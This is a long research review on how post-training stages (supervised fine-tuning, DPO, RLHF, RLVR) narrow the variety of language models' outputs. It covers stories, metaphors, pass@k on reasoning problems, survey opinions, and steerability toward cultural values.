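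Over many examples, however, the updates cancel out when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, as in pretraining. Pretraining text contains many continuations of similar passages, but a fine-tuning dataset often has only one response per prompt, so whether the updates cancel out depends on how much the model learns from similar prompts. A model fine-tuned with the same loss can therefore reproduce the limited variety of a narrow dataset or overfit a small one.

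Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes for the lost variety. During fine-tuning, the model learns the dominant patterns in the data and neglects the infrequent ones, and it also forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. Small datasets make the first problem worse, because a rare kind of answer may be missing from the examples or appear in very few training steps.

Their evidence comes from changing the loss. One version gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well, so rare ones count for more. With OLMo-2, this reduced the overlap between stories from 24.5 to 15.9, compared with 12.3 in the base model. A version that Li and colleagues designed to limit forgetting reduced it to 13.2. These results are consistent with both causes but don't establish either. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that training with the second version is equivalent to training with the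 ordinary loss at a different temperature. Both versions make a model less confident overall, which would reduce phrase overlap even if the model recovered no neglected patterns.

The same narrowing appears in reasoning models. Researchers often measure these models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%, while a model that always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest scores 60% on both. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) found that as pass@1 improved during supervised fine-tuning, pass@k fell rapidly for larger $k$, and reinforcement learning did not restore it.

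*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a matching result for a simplified problem with a fixed set of options: two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, do not recover diversity that a model has already lost. This agrees with the earlier analysis of equal rewards, where reinforcement learning could at best keep the proportions it started with. The small recovery in Olmo 3's Think line suggests that the proof doesn't apply exactly to real training.

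### Was the convergence already there?

Fortier and colleagues trace the problem back further, to pretraining. They used Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models, each in two sizes, and sampled 50 answers to each of the 100 open-ended Infinity-Chat prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most prompts, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The prompts with the most uniform answers also stayed largely the same, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between one stage and the next.

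This comparison left out the base models, so it can't show how much difference fine-tuning made. A similarity of 0.7 is also less striking than it sounds, because Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same median between answers that expressed different ideas. The small effect of DPO agrees with the Instruct line's results on stories and open-ended instructions, though it may seem to conflict with that line's 23-point loss.

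Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset that contains no metaphor requests, plus 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 used any of the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images the researchers expected. The fine-tuned model still had a favourite image for every topic except hope. The researchers conclude that the preferences must have come from pretraining.

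Next, they added one metaphor for each test topic and trained the model again. The effect depended on how popular the image had been before:

| Image in the added metaphor | Result in 100 new metaphors per topic |
|---|---|
| The model's favourite | Appeared in 48% to 92% |
| Its sixth most frequent choice | Appeared in 1% to 12% |
| An implausible food image | Not learned |

After training on food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich and doubt as a piece of sushi left out too long, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but can't introduce it.

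Another of their experiments qualifies that conclusion. The model learned the implausible time metaphor once the data contained five to seven copies of it. That is substantial exposure, since seven copies are about 0.7% of the small dataset and training could pass over the data up to 15 times. But real post-training data can contain many more copies of a pattern, as with the lighthouse stories that Hamilton and Mimno found. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce convergence, though it takes more repetition to teach an unlikely answer than to strengthen a likely one.

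The inserted metaphors also came from Claude, which is itself a post-trained model. Even without the expected images, 30 examples of its style could steer another model towards the kind of metaphor Claude tends to write.

Direct tests of base models partly address this problem. When the researchers began a prompt with "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama's base model gave varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before that phrase, 87% of Llama's answers compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85% of Olmo 3's answers and 76% of Qwen3's called time a thief. These base models can therefore produce very uniform answers without any fine-tuning.

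However, the tuned model's most common image was not always the base model's. With the helpful opening, Llama's base model most often described nostalgia as a time machine, whereas the model fine-tuned with food metaphors most often described it as a photograph. Nature-themed examples in the prompt shifted the base model towards images such as mist and seeds. In a preliminary check, an image's frequency in pretraining text did not by itself predict convergence. If a base model has many images that could become the most common, fine-tuning still plays a large part in selecting one. To show that fine-tuning only reveals a tendency the base model already had, researchers would need to use the base model to predict the tuned model's most common image in advance.

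### Where the explanations conflict

*Mind the Gap* (2025) gives a different account of the stages. It tested earlier models from the same family, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B, and found that diversity fell with each step, much more with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards caused little further loss. The DPO result rests mainly on two measures that compare outputs with reference texts, so a change of style could lower the scores even if the outputs still differed from one another. The earlier models' fine-tuning data may also have been broader.

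In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment, RLHF removed most of the variety of a model that had learned from many Reddit users' summaries. Karouzos and colleagues' explanation would predict this loss for a model that enters preference tuning after training on broad data. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining has already made a model's outputs converge and that any supervised fine-tuning exposes this, although a model has less room to return to a favourite idea when summarising a given post than when writing metaphors.

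The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if researchers gave the same base model different fine-tuning data:

| Main cause of lost variety | Fine-tuning on one chatbot's answers | Fine-tuning on answers by many people | DPO after the people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tuning data | Large loss | Little loss | Large loss |
| Neglect of rare patterns, and forgetting | Large loss | Some loss, mostly of rare answers | No clear prediction |
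| Convergence learned in pretraining | Large loss | Large loss | Little further loss |
| Preference tuning | Little loss | Little loss | Large loss |

A decisive experiment would fill in this table using the same prompts and responses of similar length and quality. It would also apply DPO directly to the base model, because otherwise most of the loss is attributed to whichever stage comes first. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) ran the closest existing test, in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, and found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources can preserve more of a model's range. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse instruction data would solve the problem, but they changed only a few examples and acknowledge that they did not test broad changes. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers, but they too expect this to delay the loss more than prevent it, because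 both of their lines ended at nearly the same level.

Testing the pretraining explanation would require an older base model. Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 all came out after chatbot text had spread across the web, and Olmo 3's developers deliberately trained the base model on synthetic text, so some of their convergence could come from earlier chatbots. The Pythia models were trained on a text collection released in 2020, before ChatGPT, so a strong preference for rivers and thieves in their answers would point to human writing instead.

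Knowing the stage at which variety is lost would not settle whether preference feedback originally caused the loss. Post-trained models wrote most of the responses in Alpaca and in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, so, as with AlpacaFarm, models trained on those responses may have inherited a narrowness that preference tuning caused in the models that wrote them. Researchers could test this by having one model answer the same prompts before and after its preference tuning, then fine-tuning a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers.

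## Does tuning remove good outputs or only bad ones?

Some of the variety in a base model's outputs comes from programs that crash, wrong answers to arithmetic problems and stories that drift into nonsense. Random tokens would score well on most measures of variety. A drop in measured diversity after tuning could therefore be an improvement. To find out, researchers have to filter out the bad outputs before measuring how much the rest differ.

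### Variety among valid outputs

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, it is the number of valid outputs that differ in meaning, divided by the total number of outputs. Suppose a base model writes ten different programs, but only three run. A tuned model also writes ten, and the nine that run do five different things between them.

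| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Different outputs, valid or not | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Valid outputs | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Different outputs among the valid ones | 3 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The tuned model scores higher on the new measure even though its valid programs often duplicate one another.

The researchers tested real models on 108 programming tasks and 100 story prompts. They made the programming tasks from CodeNet contest problems by deleting the question and leaving a description of the input, an example and an empty function to fill in. A program was valid if it ran without error on every test input and returned something. Two programs had the same meaning if they gave the same outputs on all the tests. GPT-4.1-mini graded the stories' quality and how much pairs of stories overlapped.

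The main comparisons used Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models, each in a small and a large size, and versions post-trained by Meta and the Tulu project. The table shows how many standard deviations preference-tuned models (trained with DPO or reinforcement learning) differed from models with supervised fine-tuning only. The researchers treat differences above 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
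|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Semantic diversity among valid programs only | −1.31 | not reported |

Preference-tuned models also had higher effective semantic diversity than base models on both kinds of task. Their valid programs repeated one another more, but the models wrote enough additional valid programs to make up for it.

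For programs, most of the gain over supervised models came from reinforcement learning, with a difference of 2.49 standard deviations. The difference for DPO was 0.39 and could have been chance. Shypula and colleagues did not pair Tulu models with Meta's, so the reinforcement learning result describes Tulu 3, whose last training stage rewarded checked answers. The result is therefore little evidence that preference judgements themselves widen the range of working programs.

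The standard for a valid program was also low. A function that returns the length of its input would pass, useful or not. The main comparisons used a pairwise version of the measure, which counts a working program and a failed one as different. A model that always wrote the same program but broke it half the time would score about 0.5, and its score would fall to 0 if it stopped making mistakes. Some of the differences in diversity scores for programs may therefore come from changes in the failure rate alone.

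For stories, the measure multiplies together the quality scores of two stories and the difference between them. Two stories that each score 0.5 for quality and differ by 0.6 get 0.15, while two that each score 0.9 and differ by only 0.3 get 0.24. Quality counts twice, and the result depends on how a single AI judge scores it.

The number of samples also matters. Suppose 30% of a base model's programs run, spread evenly over 100 meanings, while 90% of a tuned model's programs run but cover only ten.

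| Programs drawn | Different valid programs, base model | Different valid programs, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 32 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 26.0 | 10.0 |

Shypula and colleagues drew 32 programs per task, but a comparison between two models could reverse with a different number of samples. The better model for a user who wants a handful of ideas could be the worse one for a researcher who wants thousands of training examples.

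### How much of the loss is removed errors?

In their study of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues separated the diversity lost by removing mistakes from real narrowing among correct outputs. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured embedding diversity among all of a model's outputs and again among only the correct ones. For example, if tuning lowered diversity from 0.30 to 0.12 among all outputs and from 0.24 to 0.12 among correct ones, the total loss would be 0.18 and the loss among correct outputs would be 0.12. Two thirds of the loss would then be real narrowing, and the rest would come from removing mistakes.

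| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit) | 83% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% |

IFEval and MBPP probably show different results because their tasks differ in how many correct answers they allow. An IFEval request for a letter without commas has many correct answers, so a model can follow the instruction every time and still write much the same letter. A short Python exercise from MBPP allows fewer correct programs, and much of the variety in a base model's answers comes from programs that fail.

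The exact percentages depend on how researchers measure difference. Sentence embeddings show almost no real narrowing on HumanEval. But when Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs, the Think model's HumanEval solutions were fairly uniform, with an average distance of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. They contrast this with 0.89 for less heavily tuned models, although that figure comes from a different benchmark, MBPP. The comparison also requires at least two correct answers to a problem from the same model, so the averages for weak and strong models may cover different problems.

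### What pass@k measures

Another way to look for lost answers is to measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem with a success rate of 1% has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. Researchers usually draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate pass@k as the chance that a random selection of $k$ of those answers includes a correct one:

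$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With three correct answers out of 256, the estimate of pass@16 is 18%.

Pass@k detects the loss of rare correct answers, but it doesn't measure variety among correct answers. A model that gives the same correct proof every time has a pass@k of 100% for every $k$.

Most of the research on pass@k concerns RLVR, where the feedback comes from a program rather than human raters. If a model loses correct answers during this training, human preferences can't be the direct cause.

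### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's when both had 128 attempts per problem.

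Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later reported figures for a whole curve in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.7% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
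| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, while losing some it produced only rarely. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Supervised training on a stronger model's reasoning instead raised the curve above the base model's throughout.

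They also checked whether the trained model had only become too predictable. When they raised its temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. Adding a weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

### Lucky guesses and new abilities

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k counts right answers reached by faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. They counted a correct answer only if an AI judge also accepted the reasoning behind it. By this standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024.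 The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and on Minerva the trained model did not improve on the base model.

Guessing can't explain all of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each model had solved 25 of them. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24, and the trained model for 23. On hard AIME problems the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, which are too small to settle much. Wen and colleagues tested only maths, but the curves also crossed on programming problems. Those results are more persuasive because a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

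Another reply is that RLVR can teach a model to solve new problems. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a project that reported such gains after unusually long training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which models first learned functions such as $f$ and $g$ separately. Reinforcement learning then helped them compute $f(g(x))$, which the earlier training had left out.

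The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the problem 12% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts combining steps this reliably as a new capability, but also reports that performance on some problems gets worse while the average improves.

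Newer results are mixed. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Solving problems that the starting model had missed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy, after subtracting the same gain calculated with the two models swapped. When answers had to be short, most of the change came from whether the model finished within the length limit.

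The crossover is common, but *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to write formal specifications for programs, found a clear exception. After 256 attempts, the trained model had solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

### Why correct answers disappear

The exact optimum with a KL penalty makes every correct answer more likely, so pass@k should rise at every $k$. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that this optimum therefore can't explain the loss of good outputs, and looks for the cause in the training process.

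If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of GRPO's groups of eight attempts at it contain no correct solution and provide almost no training signal. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters, so the model can lose the rare solution before sampling it often enough for training to reinforce it. If this explanation is right, losses should be concentrated on problems the base model solves rarely but can usually solve in a few hundred attempts, as they were in Zhou's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B.

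*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses how gains on one problem can cause losses on another. Suppose strategy A solves 80% of problems, strategy B solves the other 20%, and a model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@16 is almost 100%. If training makes the model use A 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 79% but pass@16 falls to 83%, because the model rarely tries B.

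Despite the title, the theorem holds only if each strategy is the only one that works, or by far the best one, for some problems. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, moving to it doesn't worsen performance. The model also has a fixed list of strategies, so the theorem can't show whether training could add one.

Chen and colleagues blame overtraining. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate pass@256 is already 100% for practical purposes. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it can keep concentrating the model's answers. (One success in eight is a rough estimate, since a problem with a true success rate of 1% still produces a success in 8% of groups.)

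In one run on MATH, which has about 7,500 training problems, accuracy on new problems stopped improving early. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, the average share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64% of the training weight was on problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%.

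In the same run, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. The researchers then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, whereas ordinary training lowered it. The result is good evidence that the choice of training problems causes much of the loss, although the experiment covered one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

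Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that the two sides of the dispute have observed different stages of training. In their analysis, a model first reinforces the good answers it already finds and neglects rare ones. Once the common answers are near their maximum probability, it can discover better alternatives, so longer training should eventually widen its range. Chen and colleagues observed the opposite order, with newly solvable problems appearing mostly early and losses building up later. The later expansion may depend on the training data and algorithm, or on training for longer than Chen and colleagues did.

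### One right answer, many or none

When a question has one right answer and a user asks once, removing wrong answers clearly helps. Losing variety matters to someone who samples many answers and can pick out the correct one, for example by running tests.

Variety also helps when a system takes a majority vote, because scattered wrong answers rarely get more votes than a common correct one. Voting over 16 answers raised the GSM8K accuracy of Olmo 3's base model by 24 percentage points and that of the final Think model by 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, so two Olmo 3 models that were both right on about 49% of algebra problems make a fairer comparison. Voting added 15 points for the one with more varied correct answers and 7 for the other. But voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong, as it did for every model on TruthfulQA.

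When there are many right answers, losing some of them matters for some uses and not others. Someone who needs a list sorted doesn't care if the model always uses the same method, but someone collecting varied examples to train another model does. Narrowing can also make a model less likely to solve a problem within several attempts. On HumanEval, Olmo 3's Think model solved more problems than the Instruct model on the first attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer within 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%).

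For stories and other tasks with no right answer, nobody can check which outputs were errors. An AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories in 16 outputs per prompt, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Shypula and colleagues also found that the stories became better and more alike, which was an overall gain by their measure. A reader who wants one good story would probably agree, but an editor looking for ten different premises might not. The result also depends on the judge's taste, because a judge who dislikes unfamiliar writing will count the loss of an unusual story as an improvement.

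## Does preference tuning narrow the opinions and values a model can express?

As with stories, no program can check which opinions are wrong. Tuning can narrow a model's opinions in two ways, which Dierking and colleagues call default collapse and steerability loss. In default collapse, a model settles on one view when the prompt doesn't ask for one. In steerability loss, the model gets worse at giving a different view when a user asks for it. For example, a model that always suggests meat recipes, but switches as soon as a user mentions being vegan, has a narrow default but is still fully steerable. If it keeps suggesting meat, the vegan user can't get a suitable answer.

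### Survey answers before and after tuning

An influential early study looked mainly at defaults. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Some were base models and others had been through feedback tuning. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer options with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups. For a question with $N$ options, the similarity score is

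$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives average scores for the base model davinci and the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
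| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The tuned model was further from all three groups, and furthest from very conservative respondents. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For instance, it put over 99% on approving of Joe Biden, which is more one-sided than Democrats were.

The base model's higher scores are weak evidence that it represented people well, because the measure favors spread-out answers. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across a question's four options. A model that gives each option 25%, without any knowledge of public opinion, scores 0.83, while one that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67. The two models being compared also had different base models, as in Padmakumar and He's essay experiment, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

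Santurkar and colleagues then tested steering on 500 contentious questions. They told the models to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, or gave the group in a biography or an earlier survey answer. Most models moved closer to the group's real answers, but the gains were modest and the models still matched some groups better than others. After steering, text-davinci-002, a tuned model, had the smallest gap between groups, so the experiment gives little reason to think that tuning had reduced steerability.

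### Variation between simulated people

A population can give varied answers because its members differ or because each member answers inconsistently. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried to separate these possibilities in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, using tasks psychologists had already given to people. In one task, people chose the colour they most associated with a word, and later chose again. The researchers used each model to simulate 150 people doing this task for 199 words, for example by giving the model a different age, occupation and hometown for each person.

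The score for a word compares the distance between one individual's two colour choices with the distance between different individuals' choices. It is the average absolute difference between these distances, divided by √2. For example, if one person's two choices are typically 20 units apart and different people's choices are 42 units apart, the score is about 15.6. Humans averaged 15.82, and every model scored lower.

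The second task asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. A statistical model estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most language models scored lower, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. The simulated individuals disagreed with one another at least as often as people do, but they rarely formed consistent groups, so much of the variation was probably noise.

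Preference-tuned models generally varied less than the models they were paired with, though the Gemma models were an exception in some conditions. The estimated effect was −0.495 on the colour score and about −8 percentage points on the probability of multiple concepts. The colour effect is small compared with 15.82, if both figures use the same units.

These comparisons provide little evidence about base models. Only one of the five pairs included a base model, and Murthy and colleagues left its results out of both tasks because too many of its answers were invalid. The other four pairs compared preference-tuned models with models that had already been instruction-tuned. All the remaining complete pairs tested feedback from AI judges, so the results are also only indirect evidence about human raters. The colour score uses absolute gaps, so inconsistent answers can raise it even when the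 simulated individuals are all alike. This may help explain why unrelated or scrambled text in the prompt increased variety more than personal descriptions did.

### Describing opinions and sampling them

A model that always gives one opinion may still have information about the others. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this by telling GPT-4o how often each option should appear and asking for a single answer in each of 200 separate calls.

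| Requested distribution | What GPT-4o produced |
|---|---|
| Two options: 70%, 30% | First option every time |
| Three options: 50%, 30%, 20% | 98%, 2%, 1% |
| 1 or 5, with equal probability | 1 every time |
| 1 to 5, with equal probability | The same number in 94.3% of calls |

Across six such targets, the most common answer made up at least 94% of the calls. The collapse is weaker in some other models. GPT-5.4, a newer model, gave its most common number in 46% of calls on the equal 1-to-5 task and its most common option in 77% on the 70:30 task. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a single answer in every call on each task.

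GPT-4o matched the target distribution much more closely when it could write the whole distribution in one response. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a list of 20 answers or for the probabilities themselves, the total variation distance from the target averaged 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it gave each answer separately. The prompt stated the distribution and the model only had to repeat it, which makes the difference less surprising.

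Their test with real opinions is more informative. They took 100 Pew questions and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 simulated Americans with different demographic profiles. The resulting distributions were on average 0.46 away from the real survey results. Asking the model to estimate how Americans would answer cut the distance to 0.22. Matching the simulated people to the survey's respondents did not help (0.48).

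In a smaller check, 57 of 100 combinations of profile and question produced the same answer in all 50 calls. A profile of six traits, such as age, income and party, fits many people. If they split 60 to 40 on a question, a model that always gives the majority answer for that profile never gives the answer of the other 40%. The same consistency would be reasonable in a simulation of one individual, since real people are often consistent too.

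The gap between stated and sampled distributions widened at each post-training stage of OLMo-2. It averaged 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO accounted for 44% of the total increase and supervised fine-tuning for 41%, although the split could change if the stages came in another order.

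The base models saw worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models did not, which could have affected the comparison. To check, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and gradually moved a base model's weights towards those of its tuned version. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 to 0.459, so the change in weights clearly affects it.

Jang and colleagues suggest that the range of answers narrows because training rewards answers one at a time, which favours repeating the highest-scoring answer. A rater who sees a single reply of "A" also can't tell whether the model answers A 70% of the time or every time.

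The distribution a model describes can still be wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 airports. Each model's set of top airports soon became stable, but the sets differed between models. Among Llama models of different sizes, agreement on the top five was below 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. At most one of these conflicting estimates can be right, so users need to check them against real data.

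### Steering released models

A model can sometimes learn a person's views from examples. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models a task description and some earlier answers, often from one person, and had them predict the next answer. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as predicting survey responses and personal preferences.

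Post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what preference tuning teaches. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability that also included examples in the prompt, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2, so the models had not become worse at using examples in general. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may give models strong expectations that a few examples can't override.

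The size of the decline depends on how one measures it. On answers by individual respondents to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after tuning, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 22% and under 2% for the person's actual answer. The tuned model's top answer was right almost as often, but the model gave far too little probability to the other answers. Llama's loss rose much less, from 1.57 to 1.76.

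### Training towards one side

Released models have had several kinds of training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of pushing a model towards one view. Dierking and colleagues did this deliberately in an experiment published in October 2026. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, which represent opposite ends, or poles, of one of six cultural dimensions described by the psychologist Geert Hofstede.

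| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Question people in authority | Defer to them |
| Individualism | Put the group first | Put personal choice first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Leave plans open | Plan in detail |
| Achievement | Value care and quality of life | Value competition and status |
| Long-term orientation | Favour nearer-term outcomes | Favour future benefits |
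| Indulgence | Restrain enjoyment | Enjoy life freely |

For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each pole, which gave 12 runs per model and setting. They used supervised fine-tuning on all three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4), DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF only on Llama-3.1. They set aside 1,536 questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

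They measured a model's default by how often it favoured the trained pole when the prompt mentioned neither pole. They measured steerability by describing one pole and telling the model to answer accordingly, and recognition by asking which answer expressed the described pole. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model chose correctly for both poles, so random guessing would score about 25%.

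| Llama-3.1 | Before training | After fine-tuning | After extra recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both poles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The initial figure is 50% because it averages runs trained towards opposite poles. With supervised fine-tuning, all three models chose the trained pole on nearly all the test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability and recognition fell more gradually. Llama's steerability was 27% after 48 training steps and below 1% by step 1,314. The results were almost the same for work and family questions, so the models had learned a general preference, not just the answers to particular questions.

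Despite its recognition score of 11%, the model probably hadn't forgotten what the opposite pole was. A model that picks the trained answer whatever the prompt asks scores zero on both tests, which is worse than guessing. Llama could still argue for the opposite pole when it had to write its own answer. Its score for that pole fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means a balanced answer and 7 means fully following the instruction. Multiple-choice training evidently affected the choice between two given answers much more than the ability to argue for a view.

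### How strongly the training pushed

With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but its steerability depended on the penalty weight β. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05 (these values are again the inverse of the paper's). A model can therefore have a nearly fixed default and still follow instructions to take the other side.

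The RLHF results are harder to interpret. Llama chose the trained pole by default on 52% of questions at β = 0.2 and on about 90% at β = 0.02. In multiple-choice tests, steerability fell faster with a smaller β, but in written answers, runs with a larger β generally ended up less steerable, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests.

A possible reason is that the training objective, including its KL penalty, depended only on the relative probabilities of the two supplied answers, so nothing in it kept the model's other outputs close to the original. At β = 0.1, the model gave the answer letters A and B a combined probability of only 13%, down from more than 90% before training. Some of the lost steerability may therefore come from general damage to the model.

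Dierking and colleagues also repeated the RLHF runs after reversing the labels on 25% or 45% of the training questions to introduce disagreement into the preference data. The table shows the percentage of test questions on which the model then favoured the majority's pole.

| Labels reversed | β = 0.2 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 92% |
| 25% | 58% | 93% |
| 45% | 47% | 70% |

With a weak penalty, a three-to-one majority had the same effect as a unanimous one, in line with the earlier analysis of how optimisation amplifies majorities. The 70% in the last row is the share of questions on which the model favoured the majority's pole, so it doesn't mean that the model gave the minority's answer 30% of the time on each question. The reward models trained on the same labels ranked that pole higher on about two thirds of the test questions, so the tuned model was probably following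 their rankings, including the inconsistent ones.

### Restoring the other view

Steering and recognition mostly failed on the same questions. On fewer questions, a model recognised the requested answer but didn't choose it. Dierking and colleagues therefore trained the fine-tuned Llama models only to identify which answer matched which pole. Steerability recovered to 95%, while their default answers stayed mostly on the trained side (last column of the earlier table).

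The repair was uneven across models. One of the two models trained on time orientation kept its trained default on only 35% of questions, and one of the achievement models often produced malformed text when it answered in its own words. The recognition and steering prompts were also worded similarly, so the model may partly have learned to respond to that kind of prompt again.

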